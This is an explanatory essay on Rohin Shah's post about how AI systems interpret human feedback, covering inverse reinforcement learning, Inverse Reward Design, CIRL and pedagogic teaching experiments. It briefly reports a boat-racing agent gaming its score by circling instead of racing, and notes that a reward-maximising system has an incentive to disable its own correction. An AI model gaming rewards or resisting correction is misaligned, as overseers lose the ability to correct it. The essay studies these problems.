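# "The human side of interaction": Rohin Shah on what human feedback means and how people should give it

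## What the post argues about the meaning of feedback

"The human side of interaction" is a short essay by Rohin Shah on how an AI system should interpret human feedback and how people should give it. Shah published it on 24 January 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people want. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview from the month before, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), introduces Shah as a fifth-year PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, working with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. By late 2024, Shah was running Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Dragan's *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024).

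The essay is part of *Value Learning*, a sequence that Shah compiled from new posts and other people's older ones. In value learning, an AI system uses what people do or say to work out what they want, instead of being given a fixed goal. The sequence is about whether this is feasible.

### What the system is supposed to learn

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, starts from a reward function that an engineer has written and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, usually assuming that the person is doing the task well.

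In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay that the sequence reprints, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes for how much of a person's values such a system should try to recover. An ambitious learner acquires the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing them after the person had died, and it might spend the next few months on projects the person would never have picked. A narrow learner picks up the goals the person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Shah's own post *What is ambitious value learning?* ties the ambitious version to a utility function, which is in effect a reward function over whole histories. This function would capture what humans care about so well that a more capable system could maximise it and do better for people than they could do for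 themselves.

Shah doubts that anyone should try to build a system that infers human values from behaviour and then optimises them forever. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Shah gave the example of voting. Many people now believe that each person should have one vote. If people could one day run as software and copy themselves, whoever made the most copies would decide every election. A system that had inferred "one vote each" from present-day behaviour and optimised it forever would allow this. Nobody has had much reason to work out what voting rule they would want in that situation.

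An earlier post in the sequence, "Human-AI Interaction", makes the general case for feedback with the example of a car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A car without sensors could in principle make the trip if its programmer could predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other driver, and compute each turn of the wheel in advance. In practice, small errors would pile up until the car left the road. Sensors make the task manageable because the car only has to detect when it is drifting and correct its course. A permanently fixed utility function is like the precomputed drive because it has to specify the right behaviour in every future situation, including those no human has considered. Fresh information about what people want lets an AI system correct its behaviour, as sensors let the car correct its steering.

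Shah concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since the car's designer knows the destination and people are still working out theirs. A system that maximises its current estimate of the reward function also has an incentive to disable whatever would change that estimate. Still, if the aim is narrow value learning over a long period, the system will need feedback for as long as it runs.

### Giving feedback a meaning

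Shah's central claim in "The human side of interaction" is that a system which explicitly takes feedback must have a human model, whether or not its designers gave it any thought. Researchers use this term for the system's assumption about how a person's goals produce their behaviour or feedback. Without such an assumption, a reward function, a demonstration or a choice between two options has no effect on the system's goals, because nothing connects it to what the person wants.

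Shah illustrates this with the story of an AI that receives a reward function for making paperclips and converts everything within reach into paperclips. He treats the reward function as feedback that the system has misread, whereas people usually tell the story as one about a badly chosen goal. By maximising the reward function everywhere, the system acts as if its author had worked out the best behaviour for every possible environment, which no author has ever done. Even a literal reading therefore depends on an assumption about the author, and a poor one, so a cautious designer has no neutral reading to fall back on.

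People can also adapt to how a system interprets their feedback. Shah uses the term "human policy" for how a person actually chooses what feedback or demonstration to give, and points out that this policy could be trained. For example, if a system will treat demonstrations as optimal, the person should try to give optimal ones. If it will treat a reward function as a statement about one test environment, the person should test the function thoroughly there and need not worry much about other environments.

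Shah argues that the best human behaviour depends on the algorithm that learns from it. He does not reject the usual picture in IRL, where the human is a demonstrator who just does the task well, but he argues that the best policy for IRL differs a great deal from the best one for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. His argument covers only systems with a dedicated procedure for handling feedback, and he allows that a system trained to imitate people may learn the meaning of feedback without any explicit rule.

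Put this way, much of the argument is hard to dispute, and part of it is close to true by definition. People can still dispute whether any good human model exists, and how wrong one can be before it does harm. That depends on the kind of feedback.

### A reward function as evidence

For reward functions Shah relies on a method from the same Berkeley group. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the idea that a reward function is an observation about what its designer wants, and that the system should interpret it in the light of the environment the designer had in mind. They call the written version the proxy. Their human model is that a designer tends to choose a proxy which leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward function:

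P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how good the system assumes the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give a probability for each candidate true reward. If two candidates would produce the same behaviour in training, the system cannot use the proxy to tell them apart and should remain unsure between them, even though the designer wrote down only one.

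Shah applies this to a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

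Now suppose, as Shah does, that the designer had written "maximise score" for a training course where the way to score well was to win. "Score" and "win" would then be about equally likely as the true reward. On a new course with a lagoon they come apart. Some made-up numbers show what happens:

| Behaviour | Value if "score" is the true reward | Value if "win" is the true reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
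| Circle for points | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the race | 6 | 10 | 6 |

A literal system uses only the "score" column, so it circles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system choose the behaviour with the best worst case, so it finishes. Averaging over the two candidates would also favour finishing here (8 against 5 for circling), but it is less safe. If the lagoon were worth 30 points, circling would have the higher average, 15, even though its worst case would still be 0. Shah also mentions the option of going back to the human to ask.

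Adding a constant to every value under one reward function doesn't change how that function ranks behaviours, but it can change which one worst-case planning selects. If you add 20 to the whole "win" column, the worst cases become 10 for circling and 6 for finishing, so the boat goes back to circling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards are relative and need a common reference point. In their tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training. In the boat example, that means setting "finish" to zero in both columns, which gives circling a worst case of −10 whatever constant anyone adds.

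They tested the method on small grid maps. The designer's reward function covered dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that took the reward function literally often drove into the lava. One that treated the function as evidence mostly avoided the lava, even in a harder version where the robot had no feature that marked it. Both did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier's output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to reason from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw observations.

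Inverse Reward Design helps less with the boat than the retelling suggests. OpenAI's agent learned to circle in the game it trained on, so the loophole was already present in training, and the designers had assumed without checking that score would track winning. Inverse Reward Design assumes that the designer wanted the behaviour the proxy produces in training. If OpenAI's designers had given it "score" along with that course, it would have counted the circling as evidence of what they wanted. The method protects against surprises after training, but it needs a human who has done the testing, and Shah's post is about this dependence on human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note two other limits. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and their model of the designer allows for random errors but not for systematic ones. Hadfield-Menell later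 said on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that Inverse Reward Design belongs to the same family of "assistance games" as CIRL.

The paperclip story has dated somewhat. Dragan recalled worrying in the 2010s that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it would lack the knowledge that people care about such things. By 2024, Google's Gemini model could supply that knowledge when asked, and Dragan's worry had moved to the training target. Developers still optimise a reward model fitted to human feedback, and that model still contains an assumption about what the feedback means. They lack a dependable way to turn the system's own knowledge of what people want into the goal it pursues.

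### Demonstrations and the assumption of noise

With demonstrations the standard human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write it as

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. To infer a reward function R, the system multiplies its prior belief by the probability of each action it has seen:

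P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose a person is choosing between an apple and an orange, and the system starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the apple is worth 2 and the orange 1, or the reverse. Someone who prefers apples picks the apple about 73% of the time. After one apple choice, the system assigns a 73% probability to "prefers apples". That rises to 95% after three in a row and above 99.99% after ten. An occasional mistaken choice does little harm to the inference, because the model allows for mistakes.

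Repeated mistakes can mislead the system. If this person prefers oranges but has a quirk that makes them reach for the apple every time, the arithmetic is the same as if they preferred apples, and more data only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. On an earlier episode, AXRP (2020), Shah said that under a Boltzmann model a systematic mistake is like a coin that comes up tails on every toss, so the model will attribute the action to something the person wanted.

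The problem also arises in more realistic cases than the fruit example. Steinhardt and Evans, in another essay reprinted in the sequence, simulated a procrastinator called Alice who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days of waiting, a system that assumed optimal choice plus noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. A system that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, never did. Errors can also arise when people are rational but lack information. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes full information may infer that they wanted a walk.

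### Can any human model be good enough?

These examples support a broader objection, which Shah describes as a major argument against ambitious value learning. Any human model the designers choose will be misspecified, meaning it will not match how people really behave, so the system cannot recover the true utility function. Christiano strengthens the objection by supposing that the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. It could then predict the person perfectly, but it could only imitate them. To do better than the person, it would have to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which the table does not show. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" for IRL.

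Shah and colleagues restate a short proof of this. The proof splits a person into a reward function, which represents their goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the goals and always outputs that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. In practice, predictive accuracy helps only a little more. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work for a goal reached on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

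Shah replies in the post that it seems plausible that some assumption would let a system learn some values, at least as well as humans can. The best evidence is that people infer each other's goals all the time, even though the impossibility proof applies to them too. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah suggested that people do this by using themselves as the model of the other person's planner, and that they get worse at it across cultures, where that model fits less well.

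This seems right for simple tasks, but it gives up the ambitious goal. Inferring goals as well as a person does is enough to help with an appointment or a bug. Christiano was worried about designing cities and running companies, where the consequences spread beyond any domain in which a simple model of error is roughly true. Even among humans, human-level guesses about other people's goals do not settle how to do these things. The reply works for narrow learning with regular correction, which the sequence had already argued for. Researchers have since studied how much error IRL can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* starts from the premise that all the common models of human behavior, including Boltzmann rationality, are too simple.

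### Learning the biases instead

Shah had also tried letting the system learn the human model from data. Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators on grid maps of 14 by 14 squares. One was optimal, and five had a bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. A neural network served as the planner. The system inferred a reward function for each map, and the researchers measured the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following that function.

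The proof rules out learning from behaviour alone, so they had to add assumptions. In every version, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption is not enough on its own, because someone who maximises a reward function behaves the same as someone who minimises its negative. They therefore gave one version the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 maps, and it learned the planner from those. Another version received no rewards and started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are at least close to optimal.

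| Human model | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Demonstrator with Boltzmann noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

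Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but its performance collapsed without the near-optimal start, as one would expect from the proof. The bottom row of the table shows a more discouraging result. The neural network was only an approximate planner, and replacing it with an exact one raised the score on the optimal demonstrator to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning. Their table is slightly more favorable to learning, because the exact planner did very well on most of the noiseless demonstrators but failed badly on several noisy ones, so its average score was lower than those of both successful learned versions.

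Shah has since become more sympathetic to the plain Boltzmann model. On AXRP, Shah said that a human model mainly has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions higher, which Boltzmann rationality does. The drawbacks are slower learning and probably some wrong conclusions where people's mistakes are systematic. Shah was also not at all convinced that the 2019 paper would matter for aligning advanced AI, but said the general idea still seemed right: a system that infers preferences as part of trying to help, and checks in as it goes.

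All twelve demonstrators were simulated, and each planned as if nobody were learning from it. Shah compared this to a magic camera that follows a person through daily life without their knowledge, and called it "not a great assumption".

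## How people behave when they are teaching

People behave differently when they know a learner is watching than when they are observed without knowing it. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on cooking. Someone teaching a beginner might wash them slowly and in plain view, to show that raw meat must not touch the other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, use this example to distinguish doing a task from showing it. A literal human does the task by choosing whatever actions earn the most reward, while a pedagogic human shows it by choosing actions partly for what they tell an observer about the reward function. Ho, Cushman and colleagues add that showing depends on a shared understanding: a pause or a repetition conveys a message only if the observer knows that the actor is trying to communicate.

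### A model of showing

The model in Ho and colleagues starts with an observer who does ordinary IRL, assuming that the demonstrator is just doing the task, with Boltzmann noise. All reward functions R are equally likely beforehand, and after seeing a whole path the observer uses Bayes' rule to reach a belief, P_observer(R | path). The teacher anticipates this belief and picks paths in proportion to it, raised to a power α:

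P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α

At α = 0, the teacher picks a path at random. As α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the path that leaves the observer most confident of the truth.

Their smallest example is a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals, X and Y, are in the top corners. The inner path to X goes up first, through the square between the goals, and the outer path goes sideways first. Both take two moves, so a literal human has no reason to prefer either. But after a move up the person could still be heading for either goal, while a sideways step towards X leads away from Y. Some made-up probabilities show how a teacher can use this:

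| Path | Chance if a doer wants X | Chance if a doer wants Y | Observer's belief in X | Teacher with goal X, α = 1 | Teacher with goal X, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer to X | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Inner to X | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Inner to Y | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Outer to Y | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

The outer path is the better signal because people who want Y hardly ever take it. The formula for the teacher doesn't penalize extra steps, so the model also predicts loops. When steps take little effort, a teacher may go back and repeat an informative move.

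### Two experiments with people

To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 online workers for a grid task with three possible goals, and dropped one for missing data. The "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The "Show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves without knowing the goal. For two of the goals, one way in is more informative according to the model. The Show group took it in an average of 1.82 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the Do group (p < .001), but still missed it about 40% of the time. The Show group also swerved more often than the Do group on the way to the third goal, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for the corner. The model had not predicted this.

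For a second experiment, the researchers again recruited 60 people, dropped two, and used a more complex reward function. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or cost two points. Someone who is just doing the task takes a short safe route and may never step on a safe purple tile, so an observer may not learn that purple is safe. The researchers told the Show group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They crossed a wider variety of safe colours and went back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the Do group (p < .01). The two groups' total rewards did not differ detectably.

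The teaching model explained this behaviour better than a noisier version of the ordinary planning model did. The loops were deliberate, but a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality would have to treat them as mistakes or as signs of a preference for certain squares. Still, when Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it came closer to the true reward function with the Show paths than with the Do paths, so even a robot that takes demonstrations literally can gain from being taught. All the teachers were told to teach and had a financial incentive to do it well, however, so we can't tell from these experiments how often people would do this unprompted.

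### Why acting alone can be the wrong demonstration

Ho and colleagues' teacher only wants to inform. Someone using an assistant also wants the job done, and CIRL combines the two aims in one game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the goal is θ. P₀ is the prior probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Only the human observes θ. In each round both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and collect the same reward.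 A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total discounted reward.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both of them. The definition doesn't require either to do so.

In this game, IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if no robot existed. But acting that way is not always the human's best response to that robot, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with an example about office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

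Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human acting alone makes two staples. An IRL robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
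| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gains 4.10 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on their own. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, which covers only about 11% of the possible preferences. The theorem establishes that teaching can beat expert behaviour, but in this game it usually makes no difference. Averaged over all possible preferences, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

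The result qualifies Shah's advice to give optimal demonstrations to a system that will treat them as optimal. The robot in the office example treats demonstrations as optimal, yet the person does better by giving a slightly worse one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using what it had inferred by IRL. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map, and the researchers drew 500 random reward functions for each condition. The expert demonstrator simply maximised reward. The teacher balanced reward against how closely the path's features matched those the robot would expect from the true reward function. In the run they illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays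 there, while the teacher visits both areas of high reward. Teaching did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward lost by following the inferred function instead of the true one (F > 962 and p < .0001 throughout). These statistics show a consistent advantage but not its size. The teacher also had the benefit of knowing the robot's algorithm.

Regret also depended on how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and it was lowest when the robot assumed moderate rationality. If the robot assumed perfect rationality, many reward functions predicted the same path, and the teacher could not tell them apart.

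### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot in that simulation still interpreted teaching as doing. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built the matching interpreter, a pedagogic robot. They call it "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who asks why a speaker chose those words. The obvious difficulty is a regress, in which the human reasons about the robot's reasoning about the human's reasoning, and so on. They avoid it by requiring two formulas to agree:

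P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ)

Here b is the robot's belief about the goal before the human acts, and b′ is its belief after. Q is the total reward the pair can expect, and β is how reliably the human picks good actions. The first formula has the same form as ordinary Boltzmann rationality, except that Q includes the action's effect on the robot's belief. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

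In their cooking example the human wants soup and the robot starts out expecting salad. At one point the human does nothing. A literal robot fails to work out that the goal is soup. A pedagogic robot infers it, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The human acts identically in both cases. With four recipes, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Simulated human | Lone expert with IRL robot | Teacher with pedagogic robot |
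|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These figures describe pairs in which the human and robot are well matched. The comparison varies both the human and the robot. Teaching helped little when the human was very noisy.

Solving such games was slow. The standard method treats each game as one planning problem and must choose, at every step, a complete rule for what the human would do under each possible goal. With three human actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) noticed that this search is unnecessary because the human knows the goal, so the planner can directly compute the human's best action for any plan the robot might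 follow. With three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new method solved six in 0.31 seconds. It also works when humans choose imperfectly, provided their choices depend on the same Q values.

The solutions contained behaviour that nobody had programmed. In a game where the human wants either soup or a sandwich and both need bread, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, which only the soup uses. A human who wants a sandwich waits, which wastes a turn but is less likely to confuse the robot than adding bread. In simulations with four recipes, pairs with a teaching human succeeded over 90% of the time on average, against roughly 70% for a rational human who did not teach and 40% for a noisy one.

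Malik and colleagues then tried this on 12 people, ten of them men and ten with technical backgrounds. Each played with two virtual robots, and the experimenter told them which was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer". Overall, the student did only marginally better (p = 0.08), but it did significantly better with five recipes, the hardest version, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots. One said they chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. The evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the task had only two steps, but it suggests that people may teach a robot even when they know it isn't expecting to be taught.

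Games have since become much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier games had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Exact planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it works, except in special cases. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which a single action can reveal the goal and the players can find an optimal solution with one round of reasoning about each other.

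Their block-building example also shows that a literal robot can build the wrong shape however rational the human is. For the shape the human wants, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good, so a literal human would choose the side half the time. Seeing a side block therefore only doubles the odds of the right shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a 30% probability, it now gives it 46% and still builds the other one. When both players reason about teaching, a human who wants the other shape chooses the top, so a side block identifies the goal.

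### Learning a shared convention

All these solutions assume that the two players have settled on the same convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be several possible conventions. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or for a red one, and either works as long as the robot interprets the button the same way. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues ask how a human and an assistant could reach a good convention by playing repeatedly.

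In each of T rounds the human sees a preference, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an algorithm for each player and measure the shortfall as

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

They prove that this grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If that pair would average 0.9 a round, the players are eventually guaranteed an average of about 0.57, though they may do better. Convergence can be slow, because halving the bound on the shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

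The 63% comes from a covering problem. Suppose the human's k actions are only signals, and each of the assistant's possible responses satisfies some set of preferences. The assistant can attach one response to each signal, so the pair must find the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. A greedy method, which keeps adding whichever response satisfies the most remaining preferences, falls short of the best coverage by at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This fraction rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows, so the method always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that no efficient pair of learners can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The limit concerns the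 hardest games, so it is consistent with Lazarski and Fisac's finding that some games are easy.

The algorithms require the assistant to know only its available actions and the reward it has just received. The human must compute a joint plan for both players in every round, using all their past preferences, and follow their own half of it. They must also change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. In a faster version, the players share a random code in advance. Whenever the plan changes, the human performs the code and then spells out the assistant's new policy action by action. With four actions each and a million rounds, this takes 24 rounds per change, and the human's actions in those rounds help with the task only by luck.

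No ordinary user would do this. The participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments only had to imagine how a naive observer would interpret a path. A real assistant also has no direct access to the reward and would have to get that number from the person, which raises Shah's question of what the feedback means again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in the CIRL paper that nobody can program both players to follow one coordinated policy, but they thought computing such policies might still help train people to be better teachers.

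## Whether a system should assume it is being taught

The pedagogic robot in Fisac and colleagues' cooking game did well with a simulated human who taught exactly as the robot's model predicted. Real users might teach, or they might simply do the task, and a robot usually can't tell which. If every human model is somewhat wrong, designers need to know which errors do little harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer if it is wrong. Shah commented on a draft of the paper.

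### Four types, and a walk across the grass

Milli and Dragan distinguish two types of human and two types of robot:

| | Literal | Pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Acts to earn the most reward | Acts to teach a literal robot the reward function |
| Robot | Infers the reward function, assuming a literal human | Infers the reward function, assuming a pedagogic human |

The definitions build on each other, and the chain could go on. In theory each further step helps as long as the partners match.

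Their example of a mismatch is a robot that watches someone walk to a destination. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed, but not whether the grass is. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If it is fine, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the grass is fine:

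Literal robot: (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Pedagogic robot: (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) = 0

Both robots' best guess is that the grass is off limits, but only the pedagogic robot is certain. That certainty is justified if the person was teaching, in which case the literal robot is too doubtful. If the person was literal, 1/3 is the right figure and the pedagogic robot is overconfident.

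The literal robot's excess doubt fades as it sees more walks on the pavement, falling to a probability of 1/5 after the second and 1/9 after the third. The pedagogic robot's unwarranted certainty is harder to correct. If a literal human takes the pavement today and the grass tomorrow, the literal robot reaches the right answer immediately. The pedagogic robot has already ruled out the only hypothesis under which anyone would cross the grass, so Bayes' rule gives it zero divided by zero. A model that allows for some noise avoids this undefined result, but the robot still starts from a belief that is much too strong.

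With other starting odds, the two robots can also make different guesses. Suppose the robot begins 80% sure that the grass is fine. After one walk on the pavement, the literal robot still gives that a probability of 2/3, while the pedagogic robot concludes that the grass is off limits. Over many such cases, the pairs would guess correctly this often:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
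| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always fall in the same order. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff that human and robot share. This payoff can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

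The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better than R₁ with that human.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the partner is R₀, because that is what it means to teach a literal robot successfully.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better than R₀ with that human.

The proof requires a shared payoff and a robot that responds optimally to the human it assumes. The human can be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach the literal robot does no worse than acting literally. In the grass example with 80% starting odds, the four payoffs are 100, 80, 80 and 60.

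Shah summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter and admitted that the theorem seemed "quite unintuitive" at first, despite its two-line proof. Shah explains that the literal robot suits both humans because its designers built it for the literal human, and the pedagogic human adapts to it. When the pedagogic robot is paired with the literal human, neither has been adapted to the other.

Milli and Dragan stress that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. They take this to show that it is worse for a robot to wrongly assume it is being taught than to wrongly assume it is not. But the comparison changes the human as well as the robot, and a designer chooses only the robot. For any given human, a robot does better if it makes the right assumption about them.

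The ranking implies that the literal robot does at least as well in the worst case, because both robots do worst with a literal human and the literal robot does at least as well with that human. The average case depends on what share of people teach. In the grass example with 80% starting odds, the literal robot is right 80% of the time with anyone, so the pedagogic robot is right more often on average once more than half of the people are teaching.

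### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested how well the ranking holds up with real people by giving both kinds of robot the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The three colours allow eight possible reward functions, and the robots began by treating all eight as equally likely. Each robot updated its belief after every move and then guessed the most probable reward function. Its score was how often it guessed correctly.

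The literal robot assumed Boltzmann rationality. The pedagogic robot assumed the same kind of noisy planning, but for a modified reward:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

Here r is the ordinary reward for a move, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match these demonstrations best, so the pedagogic robot's model was already tuned to the people whose paths it was interpreting.

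From most to least accurate, the pairs came out as follows:

1. Literal robot, people trying to teach
2. Pedagogic robot, people trying to teach
3. Literal robot, people just doing the task
4. Pedagogic robot, people just doing the task

The two mismatched pairs came first and last on the list, and the gap between them was significant and in the direction the theorem predicts. With people who were teaching, the literal robot ranked above the pedagogic one, although the theorem predicts the reverse. That difference was not significant, so the data don't show that a literal robot is better for people who teach. But the pedagogic robot gained no detectable advantage from assuming it was being taught, even when people were trying to teach.

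The pedagogic robot did beat the literal one with simulated teachers, so the problem had to be in how real teachers differ from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some real teachers were not teaching, or were teaching only some of the time. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the would-be teachers. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

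In another version, each simulated person switched between teaching and doing from one move to the next. The best single estimate was that the real teachers made half of their moves as the pedagogic model predicts. When every simulated person did the same, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time. But individual estimates varied widely and tended to cluster into two groups. When Milli and Dragan simulated people with those estimates, accuracy fell to 90% again.

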